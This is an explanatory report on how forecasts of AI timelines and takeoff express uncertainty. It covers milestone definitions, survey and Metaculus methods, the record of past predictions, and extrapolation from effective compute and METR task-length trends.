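# How forecasts of AI timelines and takeoff express uncertainty about long-range progress

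## What a long-range AI forecast has to state

Long-range AI forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will match or exceed human ability and how progress will continue after that. Academics, prediction markets, research groups and AI companies all produce them. Most refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far above human level on virtually all of them. Forecasters set the exact thresholds differently, so readers need to know which threshold a forecast uses to interpret its date.

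A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. Takeoff is the course of progress from about human level to far beyond it, including its speed and shape. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AGI in 2032. Ana thinks AI systems will then take over AI research and reach superintelligence by the summer of 2033. Ben thinks chip shortages and slow experiments will hold progress back, and expects superintelligence in the 2050s, if at all. They have the same timeline to AGI but expect different takeoffs. If Ana is right, a government will have about a year after AGI arrives to prepare for superintelligence, rather than the two decades or so that Ben expects.

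Real forecasters also differ in this way, though less starkly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of takeoff as separate from the disputes over whether current methods can reach AGI and how fast AI will spread through the economy.

AGI's arrival date and the speed of takeoff may still depend on each other. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a simulation in which early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, doubts this link in the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025). He reasons that if AGI takes longer, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

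### How the idea of takeoff developed

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for AI takeoff in a 1965 paper. An "ultraintelligent machine" would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. That date turned out to be wrong. Good had hedged it, but wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow once the machine existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later tried to develop the argument using economics, notes that many people have since questioned it.

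In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the single explosion into a range of speeds. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also proposed a simple relation, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff speeds up if AI adds to the effort faster than the remaining problems get harder. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) points out that forecasters rarely say what would count as the start or end of a takeoff, so the categories are less precise than they look.

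*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines slow takeoff in a way that outsiders can check. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build. Somebody would therefore probably build very powerful AI before even more powerful AI, and the earlier version would already transform the economy. AI Impacts looked for historical exceptions to this gradual pattern and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, when records are sparse.

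A takeoff that is "slow" in this sense can still be very fast. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI output triples every year and AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output. Four years before that year begins, AI output is about 1% of human output. Total output therefore roughly doubles over those four years, and ordinary human growth is enough to complete the doubling. The takeoff passes Christiano's test for slowness, even though AI goes from about 1% of the economy to 75% in five years. For this reason Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff in detail, considers "slow takeoff" a misnomer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and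 AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year.

### Milestones and their thresholds

A milestone's wording matters more when the milestone seems close. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence, estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. Cotra distinguishes three points in the automation of any field. At adequacy, machines can just barely make progress without humans. At parity, removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would speed the work up. Cotra guesses that AI research will take a couple of years to go from adequacy to parity and up to another year to reach supremacy, so "AI automates AI research" could refer to dates about three years apart.

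The AI Futures Project has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. The table lists the main ones next to the definitions in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026).

| Milestone | Used by | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
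| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI Futures Project | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | AI equals or beats the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task |
| ASI | AI Futures Project | AI is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
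| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | AI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks |
| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | AI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |

An AC is a parity milestone in Cotra's sense, limited to coding. A SAR must also match the best people in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its forecast plots to mean TED-AI, which is well beyond what Genewein and colleagues call AGI. They mean a system at the level of a median person, and they place AI that equals experts across the board somewhere between AGI and ASI.

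The two definitions of ASI are further apart. The AI Futures Model defines ASI by comparison with the best individuals. The DeepMind definition, from Genewein and colleagues, requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system should also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten. No fixed number of years separates the two milestones, although DeepMind's sounds much later, because its definition lets a single ASI consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A large enough fleet of individually weaker systems might therefore qualify. As a result, ASI dates from the two documents are not comparable, and neither are their estimates of the time from AGI to ASI.

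### Ways of writing uncertainty down

A forecaster can express a timeline most fully as a probability distribution, which gives the chance that an AI milestone arrives in each year and the chance that it never does. Most readers see only a summary, such as the median or an 80% interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the date by which arrival has a 10% chance to the date by which it has a 90% chance.

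In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a median of mid-2032 for the arrival of an Automated Coder, with an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. Only five of the interval's roughly 58 years come before the median. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the tail is long because computing power and the research workforce grow more slowly in the later years of the model, which spreads the uncertainty over more years. Another forecaster could give the same median with an interval from 2030 to 2035, which would be a far more confident forecast.

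In a lopsided distribution like this, the single most likely year, or mode, comes before the median. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, followed a most likely course of events. When the group published its new model, several newspapers compared that old mode with a new median, so part of the apparent delay came from comparing two different statistics. The group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, though it admitted that it had not displayed the matching figures very prominently.

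A median is least useful when the distribution has two humps. A forecaster might see a 48% chance that present methods lead to AGI, with arrival spread evenly over 2028 to 2031, and a 52% chance that the field needs a new idea, with arrival spread evenly over 2046 to 2058. If modest news then moved four percentage points from the late hump to the early one, the median would move from 2046 to about 2031.

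| Summary | 48% early, 52% late | 52% early, 48% late |
|---|---|---|
| Median | mid-2046 | late 2031 |
| Mean | 2041 | 2040 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | 48% | 52% |

The median jumps by almost fifteen years, although the forecaster has barely changed their mind. The mean hardly moves, but it falls in a year that the forecaster considers impossible. The last row is the most informative, and it would be more useful if it included the reason for the two humps. Genewein and colleagues have a related worry about means and medians. They think AI progress may continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or may run into the limits of current methods by then. They argue that with growth this fast, the margins of error widen so quickly that a mean or median may not help anyone decide what to do.

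Many forecasts hold only under certain conditions. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown and no significant disruption of supply chains. An overall probability must also account for the chance that such conditions fail. If AGI by 2030 has a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is one in four, the overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. Forecasters can lose track of their own conditions. In 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not been clear whether its dates allowed for slowdowns, and that some of its authors had assumed they did not. Its forecasts now apply to a world where AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Stating conditions also makes forecasts more useful to governments, which Sarma and colleagues argue need to know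 how a date would change under different policies.

Forecasters list doubts that don't fit naturally into a calculation. Lifland's list included unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Largely because of these two, Lifland moved the median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. The size of the adjustment is a judgement, but readers can see it and disagree. Forecasters may also shift their numbers towards other people's opinions. A contributor to the discussion of *Broad Timelines* reports that doing so gives a somewhat wider distribution with a later median. Forecasters should therefore state whether a published median is a model's output, a personal view or a view adjusted for what others think.

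A forecast date is harder to use without a probability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements suggest a chance above 50%, while others do not. If no such system exists by then, nobody will be able to tell how badly the company misjudged the odds.

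Scenarios describe whole courses of events, with or without probabilities. Each added event makes the full story less likely. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts this but argues that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is valuable even when that hypothesis is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare the practice to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on its odds.

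### Doubt about inputs and doubt about form

A model can be wrong because its inputs are wrong or because its equations do not match the world. Doubt about the equations is called structural uncertainty. A typical simulation draws thousands of sets of inputs at random, runs each through the same equations and reports the spread of results. That spread reflects doubt about the inputs, but it includes structural uncertainty only where the modeller has built in alternative equations.

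Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project's median for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, mostly because the group changed its model. For example, the old version had not properly allowed for research getting harder as it advances. The group says these corrections changed its views more than the new evidence from the same months. In early 2026 it mainly changed inputs, such as how fast the length of tasks that AI can complete was growing. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Takeoff forecasts depend even more on the form of the model. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes about how to model takeoff properly mattered more, at that stage, than evidence about the value of any parameter.

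More data of the same kind will not settle such a dispute, and people with the same data can still disagree widely. Genewein and colleagues recommend using several different models and revising them often. The AI Futures Project did something similar in 2026, when it made three estimates of when an AC would arrive, one based on task length, one on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on company revenue. The three dates were close together. This is mildly reassuring about the AC date, since the same people chose the inputs for all three estimates and say they may have been biased towards their existing views. The agreement offers hardly any reassurance about takeoff, because all three versions use the same equations for what happens after the AC arrives.

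### Two families of document

Long-range forecasts fall roughly into two families. In a single-event takeoff model, one feedback loop, usually AI automating AI research, produces one decisive acceleration, and the forecaster assigns probabilities to its date and speed. The AI Futures Model is the main current example. A landscape model describes several pathways and obstacles without committing to one course. For example, *From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways, which may run in parallel, and frames the obstacles as research questions instead of assigning dates. It suggests that a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single step.

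"Single-event" is a label used here for contrast, and the modellers would not describe their work that way. The AI Futures Model moves through stages, from AC to SAR to ASI, and its simulations range from a takeoff of a few months to an intelligence explosion that stalls until more computing power arrives. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an AC within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, which leaves 40% for something slower. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) goes further and separates three feedback loops with different time lags. The landscape family also includes the feedback loop, since recursive improvement is one of DeepMind's four pathways. The families differ mainly in whether they build the whole forecast around that loop, and in whether the forecaster is willing to put numbers on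 it.

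## Surveys, crowd forecasts and their record

The most direct way to get numerical forecasts about AI is to ask people for them. Some teams survey AI researchers, others run panels of experts and experienced forecasters, and the website Metaculus pools volunteers' forecasts. As of late 2026, current median forecasts range from 2027, for a weak form of AGI, to 2116, for machines that could do every human job.

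### How answers become a distribution

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, the best known of the four. Grace and colleagues emailed people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. They reached 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They offered a $50 reward and described the topic only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI's future would be no more likely to reply. The journal version (2025) adds that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is some reassurance, but the people who replied may still think differently from others in their group who did not.

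Each person who answered a question about timing gave three points on a curve. Half of them, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted each person's three points with a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with at most one peak and a tail that can stretch far into the future. For every future year, the team averaged all the respondents' probabilities that the milestone would have arrived by then. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

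The average doesn't show how far people disagree. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2045 and Dev thinks there is a 10% chance. Their average is 50%, the same as if both had answered 50%, so it can't distinguish a disagreement in which one of them is probably badly wrong from agreement that nobody knows. The individual curves in the 2023 data differed widely. Grace and colleagues' margin of error around the average was narrower than in 2022, but they explain that this was because the sample was larger and that respondents did not agree more closely than before.

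The fitted curves also contain information that respondents never supplied. A gamma curve always climbs towards 100%, so it cannot represent the answer "never", which the team entered as 100 million years. The curves extend beyond the dates that respondents considered. Half of the respondents gave no probability for any year after about 2073, yet the combined median for automating all jobs is 2116, so that figure must depend a good deal on the shape of the curve. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes Tom Adamczewski's later reanalysis of the data and the code he released, which lets anyone try other choices.

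### What AI researchers predicted, and how wording changed it

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...", and full automation of labour is achieved when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, they asked respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

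Asked when AI could do every task, 1,714 people gave a combined 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Asked the same about every occupation, 774 people gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. The 50% dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for every task had moved by only one year.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a large change in respondents' forecasts is understandable. But their forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks that both surveys covered changed less. Those dates moved just one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, respondents seem to have revised their general outlook more than their view of any particular skill.

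The 69-year gap between the medians for all tasks and all occupations is hard to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Automating all occupations should therefore take no longer, but respondents put it decades later, as they had in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have counted physical work only when thinking about jobs, or predicted adoption rather than feasibility.

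A seemingly more trivial change had a large effect. People who received fixed probabilities put the median date for AI doing every task 17 years away, in 2040, while people who received fixed dates put it 34 years away, in 2057. Nobody knows which format gives better answers, so the team weighted them equally, and the published 2047 depends on that decision. In a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked.

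A reader can be fairly confident that AI researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but much less confident that they expect it in 2047. The team used both question formats in both years, and even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

### What researchers expect after human level

The same surveys covered takeoff. Some respondents read an argument that AI doing nearly all research and development could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and said how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. Others assumed that machines had surpassed people at every task and estimated what would follow.

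| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

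Researchers brought their timelines forward by 13 years, but their median answers about takeoff stayed the same. At the median, they saw a real chance of a sudden acceleration but did not expect it. Their views may have changed more than the medians show, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a median can stay at 20% while many individuals change their minds. Only about 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023, and none had yet seen AI do much AI research.

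Opinions also depend on where a researcher works. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers see more of the latest systems, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building, and we cannot tell from interviews which of these explains the difference. A survey of mainly published academic authors could therefore produce different results from a survey of company researchers.

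### Expert panels and Metaculus in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, unlike surveys that draw a fresh sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the panel, which draws on 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, along with members of the public and superforecasters, generalists with an excellent forecasting record on other topics.

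*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the dates for AGI that the panel gave in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if they did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

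The 2050 figure is conditional on AGI arriving this century. With an 80% chance of that, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and their 75% for 2065. Their unconditional median is therefore roughly 2057. The date is approximate because the calculation combines the medians of separate answers.

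Forecasts of what a panel will conclude can also be mistaken for probabilities. In an earlier round, panellists estimated what share of the panel would judge AI progress by 2030 to have been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and most of the rest "moderate" would also answer 23%. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

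The panel has also come to expect more impact from AI. Its members rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Over nine months, the expected rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The site has two long-running questions about it. For "general AI", a system must pass a hard Turing test and show robotic skill, for example by assembling a complicated model car. The "weakly general AI" question has easier tests and no robotics. The table shows their forecasts from the second half of 2026 beside the LEAP experts' conditional dates.

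| Forecasters | Milestone | Median | Middle 50% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (about 1,800) | Weakly general AI | September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| Metaculus (about 1,900) | General AI | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |
| LEAP experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2039 to 2065 |
| Metaculus (357) | Time from weak AGI to superintelligence | 28 months | 8 to 117 months |

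Part of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus and LEAP comes from their different definitions. A system could pass a fixed set of tests long before it beat strong professionals at nearly every task in every office job. The Metaculus volunteers also chose to work on these questions, and may be more excited about AI than the LEAP panel. Their forecast also moves quickly. Around June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, so the predicted date moved earlier by more than nine months within a few months.

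The last row is the closest to a public forecast of takeoff speed. Its median of 28 months suggests a fast takeoff, but the range runs from less than nine months to almost ten years and covers only half of the probability. Adding 28 months to the median date for weakly general AI gives a rough date of January 2030 for superintelligence. This is ten months before the crowd's median date for general AI, which should be easier to achieve. Medians don't add up exactly, and different people answered each question, so there may be no individual forecaster whose views conflict in this way. But the conflict does mean that readers should not combine these forecasts into a single timeline.

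Another Metaculus forecast is somewhat at odds with a fast takeoff. Its median for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4% a year, at which output would take nearly ten years to double. Christiano's test for slow takeoff, by comparison, has output doubling in four years and then in one. The crowd may expect superintelligence to arrive well before it transforms the economy. But only 35 people made the growth forecast, and they may disagree with the forecasters who expect superintelligence soon.

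### How past forecasts turned out

Some shorter-range forecasts can now be checked against results. In 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest to predict scores on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The forecasters predicted a top score of 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best system reached about 50%. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count such surprises among the factors that make other AI risks worse, because safety measures then lag behind.

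Forecasters repeated the error on a larger scale in 2025 and 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of outcomes with predictions by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and Todd, who is on the LEAP panel. The table combines some of those results with others from this section. The time horizon in its fourth row is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that AI completes at a stated success rate.

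| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% (2021 contest) | About 50% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Below 23% (panel averages) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
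| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Weakly general AI | January 2026 (Metaculus median in 2023) | Question still open in the second half of 2026 |

The time-horizon forecast became outdated fastest. The record was 1.5 hours when the panel's survey opened on April 20. On May 8, before the survey closed, the testing group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth experts had expected by December had already happened.

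Mathematics produced the largest miss. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave a median of 27 years, or about 2050, for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In the December 2024 round the median was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. LEAP's experts did better, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. In 2023, researchers had also named computing and mathematics more often than any other category of jobs likely to be automated last.

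Todd attributes these errors to two mistakes. In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of Todd's estimates fell between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score is low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so a forecaster who sees a rise from 2% to 4% should expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

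Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Their record on benchmarks and revenue does not make them the best guides to AGI, because they may have been right for reasons that will not apply to harder milestones.

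Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of progress. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the Metaculus median for weakly general AI in 2023 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than in early 2020. That date passed with the question still open. One miss proves little, since a good median should be too early half the time. According to Todd, most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Together, these results show a strong tendency to underestimate AI's scores on well-defined tests, but they are much weaker evidence about milestones that require AI to do everything, or about changes in the wider economy.

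### Why distant forecasts cannot be checked yet

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. Weather forecasters collect these daily, but nobody has such a set for human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the field's main weaknesses, and advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios.

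A year that passes without AGI provides only a little evidence about which forecasts are better. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a combined 10% chance that machines would surpass people at every task by 2027. If a rival forecaster gave 1% and 2027 ends without such machines, the result favours the rival by a factor of only 1.1, because the rival gave that outcome a 99% chance and the respondents gave it 90%. The same result would favour the survey by a factor of 1.8 over someone who had given 50%. Years without AGI can gradually discredit people who were sure it was imminent, but can barely distinguish a forecast of 2047 from one of 2116. If AGI did arrive by 2027, the evidence would be much stronger, favouring the survey over the 1% rival by a factor of ten.

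Takeoff forecasts are even harder to check. The Metaculus superintelligence question measures the time from weak AGI to superintelligence, a period that can't begin until weak AGI exists, and the transition will happen at most once. A gap of one year or five years would fall within the crowd's middle range, so either result would barely test the crowd's calibration.

Forecasters' record on benchmarks is a poor substitute for a record on long-range forecasts, even though it includes many more results. Math and coding scores, time horizons and company revenue all rose together with the general pace of AI. A forecaster who misjudged that pace would be wrong about all of them, so ten misses may be little more informative than one.

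Forecasters can get closer to takeoff by predicting what would happen after some earlier event. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. People could observe that condition well before superintelligence, and would learn within a few years whether progress had sped up that much.

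## Extending measured trends in computing power and task length

Forecasters can rely less on opinion by measuring how fast AI has been improving and extending the trend. If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, the wait until it reaches a given level is:

Years to wait = log(required level / present level) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose AI can complete one-hour tasks today and a milestone requires 1,000-hour tasks. If the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold a year, the milestone is three years away. The forecaster has to decide how to measure the current length, which years to use to estimate its growth, whether that growth will last, and what length the milestone requires. Data help much more with the first two decisions than with the last two.

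### Effective compute

Genewein and colleagues extend the trend in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. They combine three rates of growth.

| Source of growth | What grows | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Computing power per dollar | 1.5 |
| Investment | Spending on AI hardware | 2.5 |
| Algorithms | Performance from the same computation | 3 |
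| All three | Effective compute | 11.25, rounded down to 10 |

The first two factors roughly match the fourfold yearly growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. The factor for algorithms expresses efficiency gains as an equivalent increase in computing power. If a new method reaches the same score with a third of the computation, a company's existing chips can do the work of three times as many.

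Tenfold growth each year for ten years would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Where one copy of an AI model can run today, more copies could then run than there are people on Earth. But Genewein and colleagues stress that each factor is uncertain, and a modest error in the yearly rate compounds over the decade.

| Yearly growth | Growth after ten years | Time to grow ten-billion-fold |
|---|---|---|
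| 4 times | About 1 million | 17 years |
| 10 times | 10 billion | 10 years |
| 25 times | About 100 trillion | 7 years |

The lowest rate is close to the growth expected if investment stopped growing (1.5 × 3 = 4.5). The highest is close to the growth expected if the gain from algorithms were sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, instead of threefold (1.5 × 2.5 × 6 = 22.5). After ten years, the highest and lowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 100 million. Even rounding 11.25 down to 10 cuts the ten-year total by more than two-thirds. The dates in the last column differ much less, so this method is better at estimating when effective compute will reach a given level than how much there will be in a distant year.

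A 2026 estimate from the research group Epoch AI suggests that the DeepMind rates may be too low. Emberson and Roodman found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, while the hardware and algorithm factors together would explain a 4.5-fold fall. The comparison is loose because competition and more efficient ways of serving models also lower prices. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that tenfold growth is at the lower end of published estimates.

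Investment is the hardest of the three trends to extend. If spending started at $100 billion a year and grew 2.5 times a year for ten years, it would multiply by about 9,500 and reach $950 trillion a year, several times the current output of the world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider a case without investment growth, in which the cost of running a fixed workload falls fourfold a year. Today's best AI would then become much cheaper to run even if nobody built anything better. A job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

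Forecasters also need a trend in what AI can do, because the same compute forecast is compatible with different rates of progress in ability. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute, ability advances one step a year. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold a year.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the most widely used trend of this kind. The horizon measures task length by the time a skilled person needs, so an AI with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

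The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. People attempt the tasks and METR records their times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates each agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is 50%), and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date, and the slope gives the doubling time.

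The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A forecast that gives a time horizon without the success rate could therefore be wrong by a factor of five or more.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain. METR averages only successful attempts and estimates the time for tasks nobody completed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation tested changed the doubling time by more than 10%. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. The doubling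 time would change if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

Another problem is that the task set contains few long tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model succeeded at so much of the benchmark that few tasks remained to show where its limit was. Still, the ends of the interval are only 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the pace of 2026.

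A small task set is also easier to train for. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only about 14 tasks took people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, a range that mattered greatly for the models of 2025. The topics of these tasks are public, and many are cybersecurity exercises or machine learning jobs that AI companies already want their models to do well. A company could raise its models' horizon by training them on similar tasks without improving them as much at other work, and statistical intervals do not account for this possibility.

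### Choosing the years and the tasks

METR first estimated a doubling time for task length of about seven months, based on models released since 2019. More recent models have improved faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced its original task set with Time Horizon 1.1, which has more long tasks. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals. Yet the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, which raises yearly growth from about 10-fold to 17-fold. Over such a short period, small changes in the estimates for a few models can noticeably change the slope of the trend.

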